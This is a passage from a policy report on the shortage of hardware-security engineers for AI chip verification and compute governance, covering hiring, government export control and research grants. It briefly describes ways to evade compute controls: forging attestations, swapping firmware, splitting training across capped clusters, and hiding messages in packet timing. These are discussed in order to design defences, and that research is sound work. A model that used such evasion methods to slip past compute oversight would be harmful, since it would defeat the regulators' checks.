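Some public-interest jobs are short-term. The IAPS job was a one-year contract that might become permanent, although exceptional candidates could negotiate a permanent post from the start. RAND's engineering job was for two years, with an option to extend, and its *AI Policy Resident* (2026) job was also for a fixed term. Short terms are common enough to put off someone with a mortgage and a secure job at NVIDIA, but the IAPS compute-policy jobs in 2025 were permanent.

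There is less evidence that engineers find it hard to return to industry, and nobody has shown that this happens often. 80,000 Hours expects the opposite, because many employers value hardware skills. It also says that the technology changes constantly and that people learn most about it at the leading companies. An engineer who returned after a year at a think tank would probably have missed little, but one who returned after five years might have more trouble convincing NVIDIA, which wants recent hires to understand how to design large, complex chips.

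Confidentiality is another plausible obstacle. Engineers who leave a chipmaker usually still have to keep its unpublished designs secret. A think tank might most want to know how easily an attacker could reach the key inside a particular GPU, which the engineer couldn't disclose. The engineer could still judge whether a public claim made sense, or test a chip using only public information, but would have to be careful not to draw on confidential knowledge.

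Visas are a clearer constraint for some employers. TamperSec could generally sponsor engineers for a British visa but offered US sponsorship only to exceptional candidates. Anthropic can't sponsor everyone either, but it keeps an immigration lawyer to help people it wants to hire. In 2025, IAPS could sponsor visas in certain cases and employ people remotely in most countries. Remote work lets someone write policy briefs without a visa, but it doesn't help engineers who need to be in a laboratory. RAND preferred engineers who could obtain a US security clearance, which usually requires US citizenship. There is no documented count of how many candidates these employers have lost because of such conditions.

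### Who hears about the jobs

Some engineers may never hear about jobs at think tanks and non-profits. Longview Philanthropy describes hardware security, cryptography, AI safety, machine learning and government as fields that don't usually interact, and it offered to pay for workshops to bring them together. Chaver also found few industry meetings on the subject. Both are funders describing a gap they want to fill, but they know the field well and agree with each other.

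Recruitment can widen the gap. TamperSec advertised on the effective altruism movement's forum. Many members of the movement are concerned about AI risk, but a typical chip designer doesn't look for work there. In September 2026, IAPS asked people to pass its advertisement directly to strong candidates and not to post it publicly. This probably spares a small organisation hundreds of unsuitable applications, but an engineer at Broadcom who knows nobody in AI policy is unlikely to see the job. IAPS's 2025 search for compute-policy researchers was more open and included a public question-and-answer session.

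The Future of Life Institute initiated the verification workshop described in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The participants included Petrie, Kulp and TamperSec's founder, Jonathan Happel, all of whom already worked on the problem. Such meetings help people in the field cooperate. To recruit from outside the field, someone would have to go to the conferences that chip-security engineers already attend.

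The evidence doesn't show that chip engineers are indifferent to AI risk. Their absence from think tanks and non-profits is weak evidence about their views if nobody has explained the problem to them or offered them a suitable job.

### How some engineers got in

Public-interest employers do have some advantages in hiring. IAPS asked senior compute-policy researchers for five years' relevant experience, while OpenAI wanted ten from its security architect. IAPS also expected these researchers to help make it a trusted authority on their subject. The work can also influence products the researcher doesn't work on, as when Nvidia developed the location verification that IAPS had promoted.

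According to 80,000 Hours, an engineer can enter AI governance through a research or policy fellowship, as a research assistant, or occasionally by moving straight into a senior job, especially with some previous experience in the field. Engineers can also keep their jobs and advise researchers on the side. 80,000 Hours encourages recent graduates to work in industry first, ideally at a company like Nvidia, because that is where they will learn the most.

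A weakness of this last route, as the guide acknowledges, is that an engineer may not want to leave after several years on an industry salary. The guide suggests saving more than usual, giving away earnings above a set amount, and spending time with people who share the original goal.

Tim Fist moved into policy research from industry. He was a machine-learning engineer and then held engineering and policy roles at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company, according to his biography from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. He is now director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another think tank, and a senior adjunct fellow at CNAS. He is also studying AI chip security for an engineering doctorate at Oxford. His policy work at Fathom Radiant probably made the move less abrupt.

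Aytunç Ilhan, an electrical engineer, works on manufacturing control at ASML and is also a research affiliate of AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford. According to AIGI's page *Aytunç Ilhan*, he completed a fellowship in technical AI governance, in which he developed a threat model for advanced AI chips and looked for steps in their design and manufacture that outsiders couldn't verify. He had also worked at NATO headquarters and has a master's degree in strategy, so he had the unusual mix of skills that think tanks ask for. By staying at ASML, he avoids most of the financial risk of leaving industry and keeps his knowledge current, but he presumably has less time for governance than a full-time researcher.

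Other people came from outside the chip industry. Steven F. Comer, a computer engineer, spent 12 years supporting US government cyber operations, eight of them as an Air Force officer, before becoming a senior AI security resident at RAND (RAND, *Steven F. Comer*). Naci Cankaya has a master's degree in physics and learned about AI hardware through two mentoring programmes, SPAR and MATS. He now works on verification at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI (MIRI, *Naci Cankaya*).

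These biographies list jobs and degrees, not motives, so they can't show whether mission mattered more than influence or interesting work. They also omit everyone who considered moving but decided against it. Petrie, with his background at Intel, comes closest to the experienced industry engineer that employers say they want most. Comer's and Cankaya's backgrounds suggest that a non-profit can also recruit from the armed forces or physics departments, where it doesn't have to beat an AI company's salary.

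## Why governments struggle to hire them

A think tank can propose a location check, but a government has to decide whether the check is good enough to require by law. In the United States, the Commerce Department would make that decision. Its export-control bureau, BIS, already employs some engineers, but it hired them for a different kind of work.

### What engineers do at BIS

Engineers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) work in its Export Administration office, which reviews licence applications and writes the rules. A separate office, Export Enforcement, investigates violations. The engineers make licence determinations for investigators, ruling on whether a product needed a licence to go to a particular place or buyer. Investigators use these rulings to obtain warrants and file charges, and the engineers may later have to defend them in court. According to BIS's *Budget Estimates,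 Fiscal Year 2026*, 33 technical staff in Export Administration made these determinations for about 150 criminal investigators.

AI chips are a simple example. Under a rule BIS adopted in October 2023, an engineer multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence to go to China. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,840 (990 × 16), more than three times the threshold.

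Other cases take more judgement. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* about a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and a $95 million penalty against Cadence over chip-design software. In each case, somebody presumably had to understand the technology well enough to show that the rules covered it.

An engineer can do all of this without knowing whether an attacker could extract a GPU's secret key. A data sheet gives the chip's speed, but not how long an attacker with a laboratory would need to extract its key. The 33 technical staff also have to cover everything else that BIS controls, including chemicals and biological materials, so only some of them can be chip experts. Even fewer must know chip security, and there could be none who do.

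### More applications, the same number of posts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Export Controls* (2025) found that funded posts at BIS grew from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. Of the 182 extra posts, 104 went to a new office that protects American communications technology from foreign adversaries, and 76 went to Export Enforcement. Export Administration grew from 217 posts to 218.

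BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, up 53% from 24,782 in 2013. The number of applications per Export Administration post rose from about 114 to 174 over the same period.

The office's total caseload grew more slowly than this suggests, by 34% across the four kinds of case in GAO's data. BIS handled 5,577 requests to classify a product in 2013 but 3,700 in 2023, and it reviewed far fewer questions about which department had jurisdiction. However, an application to send AI servers through several intermediaries probably takes longer than most applications did in 2013. GAO noted that BIS's figures don't record how long the work takes.

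Export Administration also screens foreign investments and runs investigations under Section 232, a trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national-security grounds. In fiscal 2025, these investigations covered copper, timber, trucks and medicines as well as semiconductors.

BIS last planned its workforce as a whole in 2016, when it drew up a growth plan for fiscal 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials couldn't explain what had happened to it because the employees who had worked on it had left. The officials told GAO that unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. BIS concluded in a March 2024 assessment that it needed more technical and enforcement experts, but it didn't give GAO the model behind the assessment's numbers.

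Commerce has accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan. Without one, BIS will have trouble justifying hiring a chip-security engineer, because it would need to start recruiting before there is a rule that makes the engineer necessary.

Up to 2024, the main limit on the size of BIS's Export Administration was the number of posts it had the money for. GAO's figures don't show that BIS was unable to recruit. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of its 585 posts (9%) were vacant, spread evenly across the main offices. That is higher than the chip industry's 5% vacancy rate for engineers in 2022, but not severe. When Congress provided emergency money after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, BIS created 57 temporary posts and later moved the staff in 56 of them into vacant permanent posts, including 30 in Export Administration. These staff weren't necessarily engineers, and the figures predate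 the federal hiring freeze and staff cuts of 2025.

BIS can also draw on technical staff at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which review licence applications too. GAO found that this worked poorly. BIS keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that only a few people at Defense and Energy can open, and Energy officials don't always know that a report exists. Reviewers have sometimes recommended denying an application just to trigger the formal dispute process, because everyone can then see the information.

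Defense officials also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS confirmed five of these, and said the conditions had repeated the exporter's assurances or didn't apply to the sale. Even so, an engineer at Defense who works out a condition for a chip export can't be sure it will appear on the licence.

### Two requests for more engineers

For fiscal 2026, BIS asked Congress for $6 million and 19 posts to hire more technical staff. This was a small part of a request to raise its budget from $191 million to $303 million, most of which would have gone to Export Enforcement.

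The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it needed at least 19 more technical specialists to keep roughly one for every five investigators as enforcement grew. But BIS also wanted 193 more special agents. If Congress had approved every post, BIS would have had about 343 investigators and 52 technical staff, or one specialist for every 6.6 investigators, which is less technical support per investigator than before. Keeping the ratio at one to five would have taken about 36 new specialists, rather than 19.

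The next request was larger. In July 2026, Kessler asked for an extra $11.7 million and 38 posts for "specialized engineers and technical experts" in fiscal 2027. He also asked to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and to add $20 million for Section 232 import investigations, about 1.7 times the extra money for engineers.

Kessler's testimony provides indirect evidence of what happened to the first request. He said the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 posts in fiscal 2026, but BIS had asked for $192 million and 473 posts. Measured against 2024 levels, enforcement got about a third of the extra money it requested and less than a quarter of the extra posts. Kessler didn't say whether Congress had funded the 19 technical posts or whether BIS had filled any. If Congress funded a similar share of them, it paid for four to six. The second request is exactly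 double the first, which might mean that most of the 19 posts were never added, but BIS was also planning a larger expansion of enforcement by then.

In both requests, the new staff would assess technologies, make licensing determinations and support enforcement cases. BIS described the first group as engineers, chemists and biologists. A chip designer hired to classify processors could probably also give useful advice on a location check, and would at least know which questions to ask Nvidia. But BIS could fill all 38 positions without hiring anyone who had ever tried to break a secure chip.

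### Pay, shares and clearances

BIS budgeted about $316,000 for each of the 19 posts in its first request and $308,000 for each of the 38 in its second. Those amounts have to cover benefits, equipment and other costs as well as salary. Federal law separately caps pay on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most professional civil servants, at just under $200,000 in 2026, well below the lowest salary that Anthropic advertised for its hardware-security engineer.

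Agencies have some ways around this limit, including a recruitment bonus of up to 25% of salary for each year that a new employee promises to stay, for up to four years. With the bonus, an engineer at the top of the scale could earn around $245,000 a year, within the range NVIDIA advertised for a senior security architect. The government can't match the shares NVIDIA gives its employees, though, and an engineer who already owns some has a further problem.

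Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child. The ethics regulations exempt small holdings. An official can own up to $15,000 of a company's shares and still handle its licence application, or up to $25,000 and still work on a rule for the whole industry.

Suppose an engineer leaves NVIDIA with $600,000 in NVIDIA shares. To work on NVIDIA's licences at BIS, the engineer would have to sell at least $585,000 of them. Otherwise, BIS would have to keep the engineer off work involving NVIDIA, the biggest AI chip company. Officials who have to sell can apply to postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in government bonds or diversified funds, so the immediate tax bill needn't deter them. But the engineer would give up any future gains on the shares sold, and would usually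 also lose any unvested shares.

Federal ethics rules also generally keep new officials out of cases involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. An engineer in this position could still help write a general rule on chip security. These restrictions have a good purpose, since officials shouldn't profit from their own decisions, but they most affect the people who know the most about current AI chips.

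Security clearances exclude some engineers and delay others. The usual citizenship requirement rules out many people in the American chip industry. BIS might hire someone without a clearance to study published designs, but that person would miss much of the evidence. GAO describes a licensing process that runs partly through classified email, a classified website and a classified database.

Federal hiring is slow even for jobs that don't require a security clearance. Agencies have taken roughly 100 days on average to fill a post in recent years, and a background investigation can add months. A candidate with an offer from a chip company may not wait that long.

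These obstacles are hard to rank because nobody has published how many chip engineers turned BIS down, or why. They would matter a great deal to a bureau trying to hire 38 specialists quickly, but they explain much less about the years before 2025, when Export Administration had almost no new posts to offer.

### NIST and the United Kingdom

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, has more experience employing technical specialists. Since the 1980s it has had its own pay system, with a few broad bands instead of the General Schedule's many small steps. This lets managers offer strong candidates higher starting salaries, although the maximum salary is about the same under both systems.

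NIST also needs fewer people who can attack hardware. It maintains FIPS 140, the government standard for cryptographic devices. Manufacturers pay private laboratories to test each device, and NIST and its Canadian partner agency review the results. NIST's staff have to write a precise standard and recognise a poor test report, but they don't need to run a laboratory with probes and lasers.

Commerce could set up location verification in the same way, with accredited laboratories attacking each company's method. NIST would first have to write a suitable standard. FIPS 140 covers the part of a device that protects keys, and a device could meet it without producing any evidence of its location.

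Britain has shown that a government can pay technical staff much more than usual. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has advertised pay of up to about £145,000, including a civil-service salary and a technical allowance. That is about $188,500 at $1.30 to the pound, close to the American federal limit. The pay is more competitive in London, where TamperSec offered an electronic engineer at most less than half as much.

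The institute works mostly on models and software, though, so its success in hiring machine-learning researchers doesn't prove that it could hire people to design tamper-resistant enclosures. The British government has mainly paid others to develop secure chips. Its Digital Security by Design programme put £70 million of public money into a technology that limits which parts of a computer's memory each program can use. Researchers at Cambridge and the American institute SRI International developed the idea, and the chip designer Arm built a prototype processor. The programme shows that a government can get new security features into chips without employing the designers. But the technology was meant to protect a computer's owner from hackers, not to stop the owner from breaking a rule.

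### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would give Commerce a much harder technical job than classifying chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. It cleared its first committee, House Foreign Affairs, which announced the result on 26 March 2026 in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

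Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Huizenga proposed adding it to the House version (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate version would include it alongside two other bills restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

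Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last senator whose approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed Politico's report on 3 December that Scott had signalled his support for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the combined defence package, which was due within days. As of 5 December 2026, the Act is therefore likely to become law soon, though its final wording may differ from Huizenga's June text.

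The June text would set the following timetable. The dates assume that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Time limit | Latest date | What Commerce has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Late July 2027 | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it will propose, with a plan for introducing them |
| 270 days | Late September 2027 | Publish proposed rules |
| One year | End of December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported AI chips |
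| Two years, then annually for three more | End of 2028 to end of 2031 | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed, and report to Congress |
| Two years after completing an assessment | End of 2030, for the first assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it considers them appropriate |

The first year wouldn't involve designing new hardware. Commerce would have to use techniques that were already feasible when the Act became law, and the Act wouldn't direct it to require features such as kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to chips. Commerce could choose inspections, regular confirmations from trusted companies, pings or another method, and could vary the requirements by region and company. An agency with no hardware engineers could meet the deadline by relying on inspections and company statements.

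Choosing well would be harder, because the law would require Commerce to recommend mechanisms that detect smuggling effectively, are technically feasible and cost-effective, and preserve American leadership in technology. CSET's comparison of the main ways of locating chips would save Commerce some work, but Commerce would still have to decide whether a particular product, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, can detect a chip whose owner is trying to hide it.

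The June text also makes the final rule depend more on Commerce's own opinion. The committee's March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would have made Commerce require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires this only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it. The March version would also have made companies report chips that failed a check, but the June text lets Commerce decide whether to require this. If Commerce concluded in its first report that pings weren't ready, it could leave them out of the rule.

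Officials without their own expert would have to base that conclusion largely on what they heard from chip companies, which have an interest in the answer. The industry's association has publicly doubted that tracking would work. According to Newsroom America, the bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the technology already existed, but Nvidia had not publicly confirmed it.

Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal experience, raises two other problems that don't take an engineer to fix. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which doesn't guarantee that they will be random or at short notice, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. It also allows but doesn't require Commerce to keep the register of exported chips that location checks depend on. Rehman also notes that the main deadline in the original bill was 180 days, half the time Commerce would have now.

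The later assessments would need the rarest skills. Commerce would have to examine how easy each mechanism is to tamper with, whether it slows the chip down, and whether it introduces new security flaws. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanism on a large scale. Petrie and Aarne couldn't estimate that cost even for the best existing enclosures. To produce a credible figure for an AI chip, Commerce would need hardware-security testers to attack real chips and probably destroy some.

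Another provision would have Commerce compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. This is closer to what BIS's engineers do now, since it involves measuring what chips can do. Commerce could waive the Act's requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies, but it would have to send Congress a detailed numerical justification at least 30 days beforehand.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the committee's version would cost a modest $12 million through 2031, including $1 million in 2026, if Congress provides the funds. That leaves about $2.2 million a year after 2026, which would pay for seven people at $316,000 each if Commerce spent it all on staff. Commerce could afford one engineer from each of the five professions that a location check draws on, at about $1.6 million a year, but the remaining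 $600,000 or so would not pay for a laboratory.

Time is a bigger constraint than money. If Commerce advertised the five posts on the day the Act became law and filled them in the federal average of about 100 days, the new engineers would start 110 days before the first report was due. Some would still be waiting for clearances, and anyone recently employed by Nvidia might have to stay out of cases involving the company. Congress would also have to fund the posts first. The engineers could help with the final rule and the later assessments, but Commerce would probably have to choose its first mechanisms with its existing staff and outside advice.

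## Getting the expertise without hiring it

An organisation that can't hire a chip engineer can pay another group to build a prototype, ask academics to find the flaws in a proposal, or choose a design that ordinary engineers know how to make. AI tools can now do some of the work as well.

### Grants

In 2025, Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million in total for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). It wanted mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years, so it favoured firmware updates and devices that fit existing chips.

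Longview required a location-verification project to set up landmark servers, exchange secure messages with leading Nvidia GPUs, locate a chip to within about 100 to 500 km, and resist sophisticated spoofing. The existing prototype trusted the server's CPU, and Longview wanted someone to fix that weakness, for example by having the GPU sign the reply itself or by running an encrypted channel from the GPU to the landmark. Its other priorities included offline licensing on current Nvidia chips, sensors that use power or heat to tell whether GPUs are training a model, and tamper-resistant cases for GPUs already in use.

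Longview offered to pay for attacks on these mechanisms too. It would consider funding a dedicated team, a closed competition for vetted experts, or an open competition. It wanted the results to convince people without technical training, which would help legislators.

The most ambitious idea was a focused research organisation, which employs people full-time to develop a single technology. It would build FlexHEG within two to three years, with a first grant of up to $10 million. Longview looked for founders who had designed, manufactured and secured complex hardware in industry. A grant can pay such people, but somebody still has to find them, and think tanks struggle to hire the same people.

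There seems to be no public list of the projects that Longview Philanthropy chose. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, but Longview offers the fund's grant report to prospective donors of more than $100,000. In a review of its 2025 work, Longview said it had "helped catalyze" the field of HEMs but did not name the recipients.

There is also no public sign that the FlexHEG organisation exists. If it had started soon after the call closed in June 2025, it would now be about halfway to a three-year deadline. It could be working quietly, but a group that needed so many specialists would probably be advertising for them. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, recommended that the US government back a focused research organisation or a programme like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.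 Government backing would remove the dependence on a few donors, but founders would be just as hard to find.

More is known about an earlier round of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants from the Future of Life Institute and two entrepreneurs, Jaan Tallinn and Blake Borgeson.

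| Recipient | Recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects, on security layers and standards) | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | $29,000 |
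| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

Three companies account for about three-quarters of the $4.1 million round. At the midpoint of TamperSec's San Francisco salary range, the full amount would pay for about 30 person-years of work, with nothing left for equipment. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a first FlexHEG would take 40 to 90 person-years. The round could therefore pay for useful parts of the design, but not for a finished product.

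### University researchers

In August 2024, researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy held a workshop that led to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Its ten authors include Petrie, Gabriel Kulp (then at RAND) and several university specialists in hardware security, such as Vincent Immler of Oregon State.

The policy researchers presumably supplied most of the goals, and the engineers most of the attacks and circuit details, though all ten signed the whole paper. Its discussion of cluster size shows why both groups were useful. Kulp and his colleagues had already proposed limiting each chip's high-speed connections to a fixed set of other chips. But chips in large clusters fail regularly, so technicians need a way to replace one without creating a loophole.

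The paper therefore describes a more flexible version, in which each chip would check the cryptographic identity of any chip that tried to connect and refuse connections above a cap that only a regulator could change. Chips could also encrypt everything they send one another, so that whoever controlled the keys would control the size of the cluster.

The paper also describes a cheap attack in which a developer divides a training run among several permitted clusters and tampers with only a few chips, which pass averaged results between the clusters. Breaking one chip might be expensive, but the developer wouldn't have to break thousands. Someone who knew only the policy goal could easily miss this attack.

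The workshop produced a research agenda but no device. One open question in the paper is whether the list of permitted chips can be updated securely after manufacture, and settling it would require building a prototype and attacking it. Aidan O'Gara, one of the paper's lead authors, is now Longview's AI programme officer, and Longview's call cites the paper. But O'Gara and his co-authors presented it in July 2025 in a ten-minute talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, where few chip-security engineers would have heard it.

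### Contract engineers and borrowed attackers

A client can buy engineering by the project from a firm like Amodo Design, the consultancy that Chaver mentioned as a model. According to its *Firmware Engineer* job advertisement, Amodo has a workshop in Sheffield and has doubled in size every year since 2023. Most project teams have about four people, and most projects last two to eight months. Amodo asks applicants for experience with embedded software, production firmware and FPGAs, but not for knowledge of AI policy, so it can recruit from a much larger group than a think tank can.

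In summer 2026, Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot combines network taps, which record traffic, with recomputation, in which an inspector reruns some of the declared work and checks that the output matches. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Amodo has also used programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth of a tray of AI chips. MIRI found in experiments that such limits can distinguish training a model from running one.

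Another Amodo project tested how long it takes to wipe a machine's memory, which would help an inspector confirm that the owner hasn't hidden an undeclared model there. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates from experiments on H200s that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, because writing to its disks is slow. Without the disks, a GB200 compute tray would take about 43 minutes. A data centre might tolerate losing 43 minutes of work before an inspection but would be much less willing to lose a day. A policy analyst could have proposed the wipe without knowing that the disks would make it so slow.

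Contracts of this length suit prototypes. Four people working for eight months provide about 2.7 person-years, which is enough for the low estimate for a FlexHEG case but far short of the 12 to 44 person-years that Petrie and Aarne estimated for its processor. A client could commission several projects in a row, but would need enough technical knowledge to specify each one and judge the result.

The client also needs someone else to attack the result. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* notes that Amodo rates adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid is starting an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, which will supply the data centre and the attackers. The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid can't review it in advance. Both have agreed to publish the results, including any failures.

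The first tests will use two servers with eight H100s each. Lucid will try to prove where the GPUs are, how the owner uses them and which model they have loaded. The attackers will try to substitute firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings and tamper with the machines. Lucid also aims to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%.

Having the institute test the system is a good way to get rare skills, because it already employs the testers and has less reason than Lucid to want the system to pass. But 16 GPUs are far fewer than a frontier cluster has. Lucid says nobody has solved scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and making sure each is properly installed.

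### Fellows and part-time advisers

Fellowships and similar programs have produced some of the field's more original ideas at low cost. Wayne Tee developed GPU fingerprinting during a fellowship at Pivotal Research, working with Happel of TamperSec. A design for a network tap came out of a challenge run by Apart Research, according to Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues published the design in June 2026 as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which shows how two countries could check each other's taps without trusting the same chip.

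Follow-up is harder because a fellow who has finished a paper may have to find another job before continuing the work. Someone still has to establish whether Tee and Happel's fingerprints are secure, for example, and without an employer or a long grant, they would have to do it in their spare time.

Engineers can also advise without leaving their jobs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya set out a complete design and asked specialists to correct it. The approach relies on Cunningham's law, the idea that people online are quicker to correct a wrong answer than to answer a question. Some questions about the design are narrow enough for an industry engineer to answer in an evening, such as how many packets a tap should combine into each hash.

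Other questions would take far longer. Cankaya says the section on possible attackers is underdeveloped and needs help from security experts, who would have to study the whole system. Volunteers rarely have weeks to spare, and those who work for chipmakers are also bound by confidentiality.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

Cankaya's design avoids much of the hardest chip work by leaving the GPU unmodified. Suppose China has to show the United States what one of its data centres has been running. Inspectors would fit an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, to the cables that connect groups of servers to the outside world. The splitter sends a copy of the light to a network tap. Because the splitter has no circuits in which anything could be hidden, both countries can examine it under a microscope.

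The tap turns the traffic into hashes and sends only those to the American inspectors. China keeps the original data, receives a copy of everything the tap sends, and recalculates the hashes to check that the tap isn't leaking secrets.

Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and China has to supply the matching data to isolated computers inside the data centre. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party, rerun the work and compare their results. Only an agreed verdict leaves the data centre. China fails the check if it has lost or changed the data, because the hashes won't match.

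Inspectors can check a small random sample of records and still be likely to find a violation. If one record in 1,000 came from a forbidden job and they examined 3,000, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one such record. This assumes that every record is equally likely to be chosen and that the inspectors recognise any violation they examine.

The design needs no new firmware from Nvidia and no case that destroys the GPU if tampered with. Guards, cameras and random inspections would protect the equipment well enough against a government that wants to cheat without being caught, but one that no longer cared about being caught could disconnect the taps. Cankaya gives installation within weeks or months as a requirement, not a forecast. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an estimated lead time of one to three years for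 a FlexHEG retrofit.

Much of the equipment already exists. Deutsche Börse, the German stock-exchange operator, used 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But a stock exchange trusts its own devices, whereas those used to govern AI compute would have to resist attack by a state.

Participants in the 2026 verification workshop in Berkeley discussed which hardware to use for the taps. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with because they contain ordinary processors, which a software engineer can reprogram in an afternoon. But the software on those processors also gives attackers something to exploit. An FPGA can do the same job in fixed circuits without running any software, so there is much less to attack. However, engineers who can design those circuits are scarcer, and each change takes longer to make and test.

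It seems sensible to start with network cards and move to FPGAs once the design has settled. A successful demonstration on network cards would show that the tap can record the right data, but not that it can withstand an attack.

Some parts of the system don't exist yet. It needs an "active warden", a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, such as those encoded in the timing of packets. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and nobody has built one on an FPGA. Amodo is investigating whether simple splitters work on the fastest links in a data centre. If they don't, the taps may be limited to the slower connections to the outside, which carry the text going in and out but little of the traffic between GPUs during training.

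Off-chip monitoring therefore replaces some rare skills with others. After the Berkeley workshop, the field still wanted FPGA and data-centre network engineers, specialists in silicon photonics (optical circuits on chips), mixed-signal engineers, cryptographers, formal verification researchers and hardware-security specialists. It also wanted engineers who build hardware for high-frequency trading, because they use FPGAs to process network data extremely quickly, which is close to what a tap does. Few think tanks would have thought to approach these engineers, and the very high pay at trading firms is an obstacle to hiring them.

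### What AI tools can take over

Circuit design and firmware are now the easiest parts to hand to AI. Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* describes an AI accelerator from Architect Labs. An AI system generated its circuit description, tests, firmware, drivers and low-level programs in under two weeks, and the design runs AI models on an FPGA. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites AI agents for chip design and verification that the established design-software companies Cadence and Siemens announced in February 2026. It also cites HWE-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on repairing real hardware bugs.

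A circuit that hashes network packets is much simpler than an AI accelerator, so one good FPGA engineer with these tools could probably build a tap that once needed a small team. FPGAs suit this way of working because the engineer can load a new version and test it without waiting for a factory, whereas fixing a mistake in finished silicon could take months.

Checking that a design is secure takes more work than checking that it functions. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* finds that language models can greatly speed up threat modelling, test planning and the choice of countermeasures, but that engineers still have to check the output with simulations and formal proofs. Computers can run those checks too if the engineer has the design files. A team would have them for a tap it built itself, but not for an H100.

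Tee and Happel used language models for ideas and experimental code, but still had to work by trial and error. A better model might have run the trials faster, but it couldn't have looked up Nvidia's unpublished circuit diagrams or made a GPU accept new firmware without Nvidia's signature.

Physical testing also remains slow. An AI model can write the program that disturbs a chip's voltage and search the measurements for a cryptographic key, but a person still has to prepare the chip, connect the probes and replace the chips that break. Testing enclosures takes similar manual work.

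Some verification work needs only software. *Fides*, for example, is a working open-source implementation of a tap that hashes packets. Its developer judges that software alone could advance at least part of 11 of the 17 engineering tasks in Amodo's plan. AI tools should help most with those parts. An organisation that can afford only one hardware engineer may therefore do better to hire someone who can run a laboratory than someone who mainly writes firmware.

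## What has stalled, what has proceeded, and how far the shortage explains it

Few engineers work on compute governance, and funders and recruiters in the field often say that this shortage holds it back. The main obstacle could still be something else. For example, hiring another firmware engineer won't help if no chipmaker will ship a working prototype.

### Four possible constraints

Four things could plausibly hold a mechanism back: too few engineers, too little money, chipmakers who won't cooperate, or governments that don't ask for it. Each would produce a different pattern in what stalls and what proceeds. The binding constraint is the one that has to ease before anything else makes much difference.

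If engineers were the binding constraint, employers with plenty of money would be unable to fill well-paid jobs. Funded projects would start late, and work that had been stuck for a year would progress soon after the right specialist arrived.

A shortage of money would leave qualified teams with plans but no budget. Their work would begin when a grant arrived and stop when it ran out.

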